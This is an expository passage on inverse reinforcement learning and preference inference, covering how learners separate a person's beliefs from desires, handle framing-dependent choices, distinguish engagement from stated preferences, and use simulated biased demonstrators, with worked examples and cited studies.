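*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example where this matters. A man is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. With the insurance, she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't, so if money is equally useful to her in both cases, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth nine times as much to her in that case,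 the same indifference means she thinks his chance is 50%.

The example goes back to an exchange that includes the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage admitted the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Every way of dividing her choices into beliefs and utilities predicts the same bets, so some theorists thought the problem hardly mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), Tsakas objects that people often want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future prices wants to know what the expert believes, not which house the expert will buy. A helper that knows more than the person it helps also has to separate her beliefs from her desires, because it should act on her desires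 but not on her mistaken beliefs.

### Three explanations of a missed deadline

Priya is a student with an essay due every Friday. Each essay takes three evenings, so she has to start by Wednesday. In a typical week she goes out on Wednesday, works on Thursday and Friday, and misses the deadline. We suppose that an evening out is worth 2 to her and that β = 1. She goes out on 73% of Wednesdays, so working must seem worth 1 to her.

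The value she sees in working on Wednesday is the weight she gives to the future, times how much she thinks the work raises her chance of finishing, times the value of being on time. Many combinations of these three factors give a value of 1.

| Human model | Weight on the future | Believed rise in her chance of finishing | Value of being on time | Wednesdays she works once she knows the essay takes three evenings |
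|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 100 points | 1 | 27% |
| Present bias | 0.25 | 100 points | 4 | 27% |
| False belief | 1 | 25 points | 4 | 88% |

According to the noise model, Priya cares more about going out than about the deadline, and she starts on time only by accident. According to the present-bias model, she cares more about the deadline but gives in when Wednesday comes. According to the false-belief model, she cares about the deadline as much as in the present-bias model but thinks she can probably finish in two evenings. She could also be both somewhat impatient, with a weight of 0.5, and somewhat overconfident, with a believed rise of 50 points.

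A helper should treat her differently in each case, leaving her alone if the noise model is right and telling her how long the essay takes if she has a false belief. If she is present-biased and knows it, on Monday she would accept a contract to work on Wednesday, because both the evening out and the deadline are in the future and meeting the deadline is worth more. In the other two cases she would refuse, because she would expect to lose an evening worth 2 for a benefit of 1.

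Priya's work on Thursdays may help a learner choose among the three models. If late essays earn no marks, a student who knew on Wednesday that she would miss the deadline would have no reason to work on Thursday. Priya does work then, which suggests that she still expects to finish on time. A learner with only the noise model would have to treat that work as another error or conclude that she enjoys writing essays. If late essays do earn marks, all three models can explain why she works on Thursdays.

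### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues included false beliefs in their model of people walking to restaurants. Each simulated walker starts with a probability that each place is open, updates it when he observes something new, and chooses according to expected value.

In one case, the walker takes the long route to the vegetarian cafe, as a sophisticated walker would to avoid the donut store. The noodle shop is closed, but the learner doesn't know whether the walker was aware of this. He may have been avoiding temptation or choosing very noisily, or he may have set out for noodles and gone to the cafe instead. If he strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the route is most plausible when he values noodles highly. Otherwise, the value he places on noodles doesn't affect how well the model explains the route. The learner therefore can't infer how much he values noodles without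 also inferring what he believed about the shop.

The people who explained these routes in their own words did something similar. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds, which few answers fell outside, and matched each kind to a setting in the model. For example, they matched "he thought the noodle shop was open" to the walker believing, with a probability above 0.85, that the shop was open. Only the participants who knew that the walker was well informed put temptation first. This suggests that what people know about someone affects how they explain his behavior, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

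### Learning how someone thinks the world works

Hana may be wrong about the state of the world, but Priya is wrong about its dynamics, because she thinks two evenings of work will produce a finished essay. Skalse and Abate have proved that even a small error about the dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics by assuming that her actions are nearly optimal in the world as she imagines it.

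A learner cannot estimate these beliefs from what happens after each action, because that shows how the world works and not what she expected. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, instead works backward from her choices:

1. The learner watches her perform several tasks whose reward functions it already knows.
2. It assumes that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using Q-values that fit her imagined dynamics T. For task i, these satisfy Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) and T gives the probabilities of the next state s′.
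3. It searches for the T and the Q-values that make her actions most probable, with a penalty for breaking the equation in step 2. The Q-values can differ between tasks, but T has to be the same for all of them.
4. It uses T to interpret her actions in tasks whose goal it does not know.

One known task is usually not enough to identify a player's beliefs about the controls. Suppose she has confused two buttons and presses "left" to reach a flag on her right. She may think that "left" moves her right, or that it moves her toward that flag wherever she is. If she presses "right" when the flag is on her left, only the first explanation still works. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to states that the player could really reach in one step, which helped when her beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere. In principle the algorithm could estimate the rewards at the same time, but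 they found that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated players whose beliefs they had chosen. One player moved an object as though it had no inertia, and so kept overshooting the target. The algorithm recovered this belief. In another test, players had mixed up the four direction buttons on a 7 × 7 grid. Standard IRL failed to infer what they wanted when it assumed they knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the dynamics the algorithm had learned. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned dynamics. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

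Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the learner nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with an assistant, in varying order. The learner inferred that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. For each action a player took, the assistant computed where it would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the spacecraft closest to there in the real game.

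With the assistant, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They changed what they were doing more quickly, taking 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but not that the players believed in them. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as though the game were slower. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too demanding. The researchers also knew the players' goal, so only the simulations tested whether the method helps a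 learner infer what people want.

### What economists assume about beliefs

Rawat and Rust explain the general difficulty by counting unknowns. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, behavior provides only 10 numbers, the probability of one action in each state. The demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics involve 180 unknowns, because there are 20 combinations of state and action, each with 9 independent probabilities for the next state. The rewards and the discount factor add more unknowns.

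Economists usually reduce the number by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate these probabilities from data and infer only the rewards. Rawat and Rust consider this a strong assumption and point out that "model-free" IRL also relies on it. Such methods don't specify dynamics, but they use what actually happened in place of what people expected. They would treat Priya as though she had known how long her essay would take, and would make the same error about people who rate an AI system's work after seeing only part of what it did.

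*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that people's preferences are easier to identify when their decisions are more uncertain, as long as their beliefs are correct. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. A doctor who only saw clear cases would reveal much less. But if the first doctor thinks the chance is 50% when it is really 20%, then she considers the two errors equally bad.

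The other approach is to assume that the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Axel Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players choose where to aim each serve. The researchers set the reward to 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that beliefs could take, which let them infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain the players' suboptimal choices. The assumption about rewards is more believable in professional tennis than almost anywhere else, but a player who avoided one kind of serve because it hurt her shoulder would still seem to have a false belief about how well it worked.

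### When the model of the world is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new situation without knowing the agent's model of the world. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that chooses what is best according to its own model. Their main results depend on two favorable assumptions: the observer can see how good each outcome is for the agent, and the agent is right about what its decisions do in the environment where the observer watches it.

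In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its new patients also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a level that 40% of earlier patients had naturally. A worked for everyone in that 40%, and B worked for half of them, so this group adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A's average advantage over all patients. Nobody has seen how A and B work in the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so that group could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The system may therefore believe that A is worse by 0.4, better by 0.8, or anything in between, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

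Weaker assumptions allow a wider range of beliefs.

| What the observer can assume | Advantage of A in the system's view |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs were right in the old environment, and its goal is known | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its beliefs there may have been off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| At least 90% of outcomes that count as good also count as good for its unknown goal | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Nothing connects its goal to the measured outcome | −1 to 1 |

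If the system knows that something has changed but not how, the learner can't rule anything out from the system's past behavior. Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range, and so can knowing something about which causes it takes into account. Priya is a harder case than the one in the first row because her beliefs are wrong even in the environment where the learner observes her. But these ranges include every model of the world that fits the data, however strange, and a learner may have good reason to think some are unlikely.

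### Evidence that separates beliefs from desires

The easiest way to find out what Priya believes is to ask her. If she says an essay takes two evenings, and the learner knows how much weight she gives to the future, the learner can infer how much she values being on time. But people sometimes report what they hope, or what they think the listener wants to hear, and they don't always act on the beliefs they report.

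Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to be honest. But such a payment is a bet, so the paralyzed man's wife could again give a misleading answer. Tsakas suggests asking her to bet on something that she does not care about once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Suppose he joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Her bets show that if he recovers, she will think there is a 40% chance that he had the placebo, and that if he doesn't, she will think the chance is 67%. Each of these bets pays out in only one of the two states, so the value of money in that state cancels out. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

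0.4r + 0.67(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.625. Her probability that he recovers and had the placebo is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo shows that she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovering without the drug. Her insurance decision then implies that money is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers. The method fails if she worries about the drug's side effects or does not believe that the trial is random. It also assumes that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and Tsakas notes that researchers would need further data to correct for people who don't.

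A person's behavior in tasks with known goals, such as Lunar Lander and tennis, also reveals her beliefs. This behavior is misleading if her goal differs from the one the researcher assumed. The learner also has to assume that she brings the same beliefs to other tasks. Priya may judge her time well in an exam, where she can see a clock, but badly when she writes an essay at home. Practice can change beliefs too, but Reddy and colleagues assume that they stay fixed.

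Finally, the learner can tell Priya that essays take three evenings and see what she does. If she then starts working on 88% of Wednesdays, her earlier choices were probably due to a false belief. But the conversation may also remind her of the deadline or make her want to please whoever is watching. If she changes less, she may care less about being on time, or she may not fully believe what she heard. Suppose she raises her estimate of how much working on Wednesday will help from 25 points to only 50. Working then seems worth 2 to her, the same as going out, so she works on half of all Wednesdays. A learner that assumed she fully believed what she heard would conclude that being on time is worth 2 to her, when it is worth 4.

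## A demonstrator whose choices depend on how options are presented

Priya had a good reason to change her plans when she learned how long an essay takes. People also change their choices for reasons unrelated to the options, such as the order of a list or when someone asks. A learner that sees such reversals can keep only the comparisons that never reverse, decide which choices to trust, or model the process behind the choices. These methods lead to different conclusions from the same behavior, and the conclusions sometimes contradict each other.

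### One diner with two rankings

Ines eats at a canteen that takes orders either a day ahead or at the table. A day ahead, she ranks soup first, then salad, then cake. At the table, she ranks cake first, then soup, then salad.

| Menu | Her order a day ahead | Her order at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Soup | Soup |
| Soup, cake | Soup | Cake |
| Salad, cake | Salad | Cake |
| Soup, salad, cake | Soup | Cake |

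Present bias could explain this, but so could the smell of the cake or the layout of the menu. She always makes the same choice in the same setting, so it isn't noise. A Boltzmann learner that ignores the setting infers that she prefers cake to soup if its data cover only her choices at the table, and soup to cake if they cover only choices she made a day ahead.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed keeping only what the choices agree on. They describe a choice situation as a menu plus an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but should not count when someone evaluates the options. For Ines, the ancillary condition is the time of ordering. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if she never picks the second in any situation where the first is available.

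Soup passes this test against salad because she never picks salad in the four situations that offer both. Her choices reverse in the other two comparisons, so "soup over salad" is the only ranking left. A helper choosing from the full menu can rule out salad but can't decide between soup and cake.

The surviving comparisons cannot form a circle. If soup beat salad, salad beat cake and cake beat soup, Ines could pick nothing from a menu of all three, because each dish would lose to another. Since she does pick something, at least one dish always remains acceptable. This argument requires the learner to know what she would choose from every menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that makes more comparisons will sometimes overrule a choice the learner trusts.

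The word "never" makes the rule fragile when people's choices are noisy. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually picks every option, so a single careless order of salad would remove the last comparison. Before applying the rule, the learner has to work out what Ines usually chooses in each situation.

### Which choices to trust

If the learner counts only the day-ahead orders, nothing contradicts them, and it again recovers a full ranking, with soup first, then salad, then cake. If it counts only the orders at the table, the ranking is cake, then soup, then salad.

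Bernheim and Rangel allow a learner to exclude choices, but they want explicit reasons. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, suggests excluding choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain are often hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the street, but this doesn't show that they are indifferent to being hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt an addict's ability to forecast rewards, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to what the addict wants.

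This criterion doesn't help with Ines, who knows what the three dishes are both times. As with Tomas at the gym, trusting the choice she makes in advance is a normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the later choice instead, on the grounds that she can appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of her. One could ask her which of her orders should count, but she would have to answer before the meal, so her answer would be another choice made in advance.

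Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, reviews two proposals. The first is to trust only choices that stay the same across contexts, which again leaves soup and cake unranked. The second is to trust choices that people make after rational deliberation, which requires information about how they reached them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, collected evidence relevant to the second proposal. They gave people an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the axiom. Because they corrected their original choices by their own standards, there is good reason to call those choices mistakes. This method would help less with Ines. If she endorsed the principle that the time of ordering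 should not matter, she would have to give up one of her rankings, but the principle would not determine which one.

### Modeling the process behind the choices

Other economists assume that a person has a single underlying ranking and try to work out how the setting distorts it. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) specify the possible distortions, then look for every ranking that could have produced all of the person's behavior.

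One of their models is *satisficing*, in which a person goes through the options in a fixed order and takes the first one that is good enough, or the best available if none is. Suppose the canteen always lists cake first, then soup, then salad, and that Ines has higher standards on some occasions than on others. A day ahead, she passes over cake and orders salad, so the learner infers that cake wasn't good enough and that salad is better. The same reasoning puts soup above cake. At the table she always takes the first dish on the list, which fits someone who is hungry enough to accept anything. The learner can't rank soup against salad, because soup always comes before salad on the list.

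In another of their models, small errors of judgment can swap two options only if they are neighbors in the true ranking. The only true ranking that then fits Ines's choices is soup, cake, salad. Swapping the first two dishes gives her ranking at the table, and swapping the last two gives her ranking a day ahead.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume instead that people choose the best of the options they notice. Their only restriction on attention is that removing an option a person hasn't noticed does not change which others she notices. Suppose someone picks x, and her choice changes when y is no longer available. She must have noticed y, and since she picked x anyway, she prefers x to y. Preferences can be inferred only from such changes. At either time of ordering, removing a dish that Ines did not pick never changes her order, so she may have considered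 every dish or only the one she ordered.

| What the learner assumes about Ines | What it recovers |
|---|---|
| Only comparisons that never reverse count | Soup over salad |
| Only day-ahead orders count | Soup, then salad, then cake |
| Only orders at the table count | Cake, then soup, then salad |
| She takes the first dish that is good enough | Soup and salad over cake |
| She makes small errors of judgment | Soup, then cake, then salad |
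| She overlooks some dishes | Nothing |

The unambiguous ranking recovers one of the three comparisons, and the satisficing model recovers only the other two. The satisficing and small-errors models both fit Ines's behavior perfectly, but they imply different choices for a helper. If the canteen runs out of soup, the helper should serve salad according to the satisficing model and cake according to the small-errors model.

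### Objections on both sides

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) objects that many unconventional explanations fit any pattern of choices, and that the restrictions needed to narrow them down are hard to justify. He adds that some people may have no underlying ranking of options, since a fixed procedure can produce orderly choices without one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) similarly criticize economists for treating inconsistencies as mistakes that hide a person's true preferences.

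However, the process models do not always conflict. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many of them are special cases of limited attention, and that limited attention supports the preferences inferred by the alternative methods.

Rubinstein and Salant mainly object that the unambiguous ranking usually contains few comparisons, and fewer as the data grow. Each new setting in which the learner watches Ines can remove a comparison but never add one. Bernheim and Rangel can answer that their ranking approaches the standard one as reversals get smaller, and that a few safe conclusions are better than many doubtful ones.

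But the conclusions can be wrong. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with two aisles and a shopper who visits only the first, which has room for two products. The four products here are cereals, and she likes granola best, then oats, then bran, then flakes. Flakes and bran go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Oats and flakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if space is left after the other cereals are placed.

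| In stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Flakes, bran | Bran |
| All but flakes | Oats, bran | Oats |
| Oats and granola | Oats, granola | Granola |
| Oats and flakes | Flakes | Flakes |

She never buys oats when flakes are in stock, because the oats are then in the other aisle. The unambiguous ranking therefore puts flakes above oats, though she prefers oats. The limited-attention model ranks the two correctly. When flakes sell out, she switches from bran to oats, so she prefers bran to flakes. When bran sells out too, she switches from oats to granola, so she prefers oats to bran, and so to flakes.

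Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would exclude the misleading purchases, since the shopper was wrong about what was available. But to apply it, the learner has to find out what she noticed, which requires either evidence other than her choices or a model of her attention. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how assumptions of different strengths partly or completely identify preferences when framing affects choices.

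### Finding the mistake where the goal is obvious

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, suggest a way to find evidence for a model of someone's mistakes. The learner first studies mistakes in choices where the person's goal is obvious, much as Reddy and colleagues studied players whose goal they knew.

In one example, a woman bets money on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake. When there are no earlier flips, she takes the better bet. She evidently believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

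The learner can now interpret choices where the demonstrator's wants are less obvious. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She expects tails, so she is accepting one less piece of fruit to get oranges. After three tails, she again accepts one less piece for the gamble that pays oranges on the result she expects, so she must like oranges more than apples. The unambiguous ranking leaves the two gambles unranked, because she reverses her choice when she has seen no flips. The method assumes that the same fallacy affects her choices about money and fruit, and that she doesn't simply enjoy betting against a streak.

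Kőszegi and Rabin also argue that choices alone may not reveal what makes someone happy, which is a reason for caution about every method in this section. Someone who always shares a prize when she can may enjoy sharing, or she may share to avoid guilt and be happier without the option. Her choices are the same in both cases. Bernheim accepts this argument, and it is one of his reasons for defining welfare by choice rather than well-being. His definition avoids the problem, but it doesn't help a learner designed to find out what would make her happy.

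### An impulsive and a reflective self

Many online platforms rank content by how much they expect people to engage with it, for example by clicking, replying or watching. They treat engagement as evidence of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest hoped the host would take it away. They show that a platform can make this mistake even if its only aim is to make its users happy.

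In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a person's behavior. Suppose Ines opens a feed of short videos. As long as her reflective self wants to keep watching, each video is worth v to it on average. Each video also takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. After each video, her reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the video hooks her impulsive self and she watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

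On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and another p/(1 − p) only because she can't stop. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average value of a session = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The table compares two feeds with v = 4.

| | q | p | Videos she wants | Videos she watches | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

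More data on session lengths would not help the platform tell these feeds apart, so this is another case of partial identifiability. The wanted and unwanted parts of a session end by the same kind of random process, so swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged, not just the average.

Optimizing for engagement can then do harm. If the platform makes Feed A increasingly moreish and changes nothing else, her average session grows from 6 videos to 20, while its value to her falls from 14 to zero. Beyond that point her reflective self, which decides whether to open the feed, stops visiting, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

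Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Even without moreish content, engagement can mislead when some content is more valuable than the rest. For example, a long instructional video may hold people's attention longer than a short one that would have served them better. Moreish content can also be more valuable, so the least moreish feed isn't necessarily the best.

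A small survey can provide information that the session lengths leave out. If the platform asks Ines how many videos she wanted to watch, she will say about five out of six for Feed A and two out of six for Feed B. The platform could also ask how satisfied she was after each session. Her satisfaction rises with session length in Feed A, but in Feed B it falls once sessions pass a certain length. This assumes that her reflective self answers the survey. The model also counts only the reflective self's preferences as her real ones, which is the same normative assumption as trusting her day-ahead lunch order.

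### Comparing engagement with what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well an engagement-based feed matches people's stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They also rated the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions, and answered further questions about the political tweets.

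The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
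| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so the audit does not show that engagement is useless as evidence of what people want. Engagement and stated preferences conflicted over political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, but participants said they wanted its political tweets less. Among political tweets, the authors' anger differed by 0.75 standard deviations between the feeds.

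The audit did not record what participants would have clicked on, so it doesn't show that any one person's clicks contradicted her answers. Participants also gave their answers in a particular setting, judging about twenty tweets one at a time for researchers. Someone who says she doesn't want angry tweets may mean it, or may be describing the person she would like to be. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

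Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have given a different result. They then tried a version that favored less hostile tweets whenever a reader had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side or overruling any preference they had stated.

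## Simulated demonstrators whose bias is known, wrongly assumed or learned

Milli and colleagues could ask Twitter users which tweets they wanted, but had nothing to check the answers against. Every test of value learning on real people has this problem, because nobody knows a person's true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe how it would undermine an experiment in which a researcher records people's behavior, infers what they want, and then tests whether a learner infers the same wants. If the researcher has misjudged the people's biases, a learner that makes the same mistake will get a perfect score, and nobody will notice the error. The researcher also can't give participants a chosen bias, since everyone already has a mixture of biases.

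Researchers can instead simulate the demonstrator. They write a reward function and a biased planner, run the planner to generate behavior, and compare the reward function the learner infers from that behavior with the one they wrote. Simulations can show how much a bias would matter if people had it, but they can't show whether people do.

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure what a learner gains from knowing a bias and what it loses by assuming the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues had already tested whether a learner could work out the bias for itself.

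### One equation and many biases

A perfect chooser can compute the value V of each state by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly with the *Bellman update*:

new V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

For each action, the update averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then takes the highest average. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this update.

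Suppose Marek can cycle home by a muddy shortcut or by the road. The shortcut is fun, which is worth 1 to him immediately. On 80% of days it leads to a good evening, worth 10, and on the other 20% to a fall, worth −10. The road is no fun but always leads to a quiet evening, worth 8. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 6.4 and the road is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so he should take the road.

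| Planner | Change to the update | Shortcut | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | None | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Boltzmann noise (β = 1) | An average that favors better actions replaces the maximum | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Illusion of control (n = 2) | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Optimism (ω = 0.1) | P becomes P × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Prospect bias | R becomes log(1 + R) for gains and −c log(1 + \|R\|) for losses | 6.1 | 7.2 |
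| Extremal (α = 1) | The larger of present reward and later value replaces their sum | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Myopic discounting | γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Short horizon | One update instead of many | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Noisy Marek takes the shortcut on 31% of days. Prospect bias alone doesn't change his choice here, but optimism, the illusion of control and the last three biases each make him take the shortcut every day. The extremal planner represents people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. As an extremal planner, Marek hardly minds a fall, because the fun beforehand is the best part of that ride. The table covers only a single update. In a full calculation, each bias would also change the values of the evenings.

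Chan and colleagues also simulated pessimism, which is optimism with a negative ω, and hyperbolic discounting.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

The simulations used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the demonstrator's planner exactly. It saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and used Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of each candidate. Any remaining uncertainty was therefore due to the behavior and not to a weak learning method.

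The measure of success was *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. A learner that assigns it a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates scores 4.16.

With enough data, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality, which Chan and colleagues had expected to be the most informative. With 30 steps, strong optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Setting n to 0.1 produces the opposite of the illusion of control, because it makes all possible outcomes of an action seem almost equally likely.

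These are the best settings the researchers found for each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and real people may not have the helpful ones. Prospect bias may have been the exception because it doesn't affect planning. Chan and colleagues point out that a planner with this bias behaves like a perfect chooser with transformed rewards.

Marek's choice shows how a bias can help the learner. Suppose the learner knows everything about the choice except whether Marek finds the shortcut fun, so the shortcut's immediate reward could be 1 or 0. A perfect chooser would take the road either way, because the road is worth 7.2 and the shortcut 6.4 or 5.4, so the learner would find out nothing from that choice. Marek has a discount factor of 0.3, so to him the road is worth 2.4, and the shortcut is worth 2.8 if it is fun and 1.8 if it isn't. He takes the shortcut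 only if he enjoys it, so a learner that knows his discount factor can tell from a single ride whether he does.

This can be worth knowing even if he should take the road in both cases. If the council repairs the path and he would fall on only 12% of days, the shortcut is worth 7.8 if he finds it fun and 6.8 if he doesn't. He should then take the shortcut if he finds it fun and the road otherwise.

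Chan and colleagues measure what behavior reveals by *mutual information*:

I(R;π) = H(R) − H(R|π).

H(R) is the learner's average log loss before it sees any behavior, and H(R|π) is its average log loss after it has seen the whole policy. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first, H(R) is ln 2, or 0.69. Seeing the perfect chooser's policy leaves the log loss at 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. Seeing the short-sighted Marek's policy reduces the log loss to 0, so the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum.

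They prove that this contrast can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action has a reward R, which is a whole number from 1 to N, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, whatever R is, but a Boltzmann-rational one sometimes takes the other, at a rate that identifies R exactly, much as Nadia's late nights did. In practice, a learner would have to estimate this rate from a limited number of choices. With β = 1, the chooser takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if R is 9 and once in 22,000 if R is 10, so telling these apart would take tens of thousands of observations.

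Whether a bias helps also depends on which rewards are possible. If the fun of the shortcut were worth either 1 or 3, the perfect chooser would take the road at 1 and the shortcut at 3, while the short-sighted Marek would take the shortcut at both, so the perfect chooser would be more informative. The simulations can't show how often each situation arises for real people, but Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in two less artificial environments.

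One environment was a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. When the larger reward was worth 4, a perfect chooser always took the detour to it, whether the smaller, nearer reward was worth 0 or 1. A planner that looked only five steps ahead went to the smaller reward only if it was worth 1, so its behavior revealed that reward's value.

The other was a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. Four candidate reward functions differ in how much weight they give to that speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again.

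| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Match between inferred and true weights | Score when driving by inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely candidates, a learner that has seen no behavior has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver who plans 7 steps ahead therefore reveals almost nothing, because she merges between the two cars whatever her reward function is. Drivers with shorter horizons also merge, unless they care enough about speed to leave the road and overtake the car in front. The losses are consistent with this, since behavior that splits the four candidates into two pairs leaves a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and behavior that separates one candidate from the other three leaves an average of ¾ ln 3, or 0.824.

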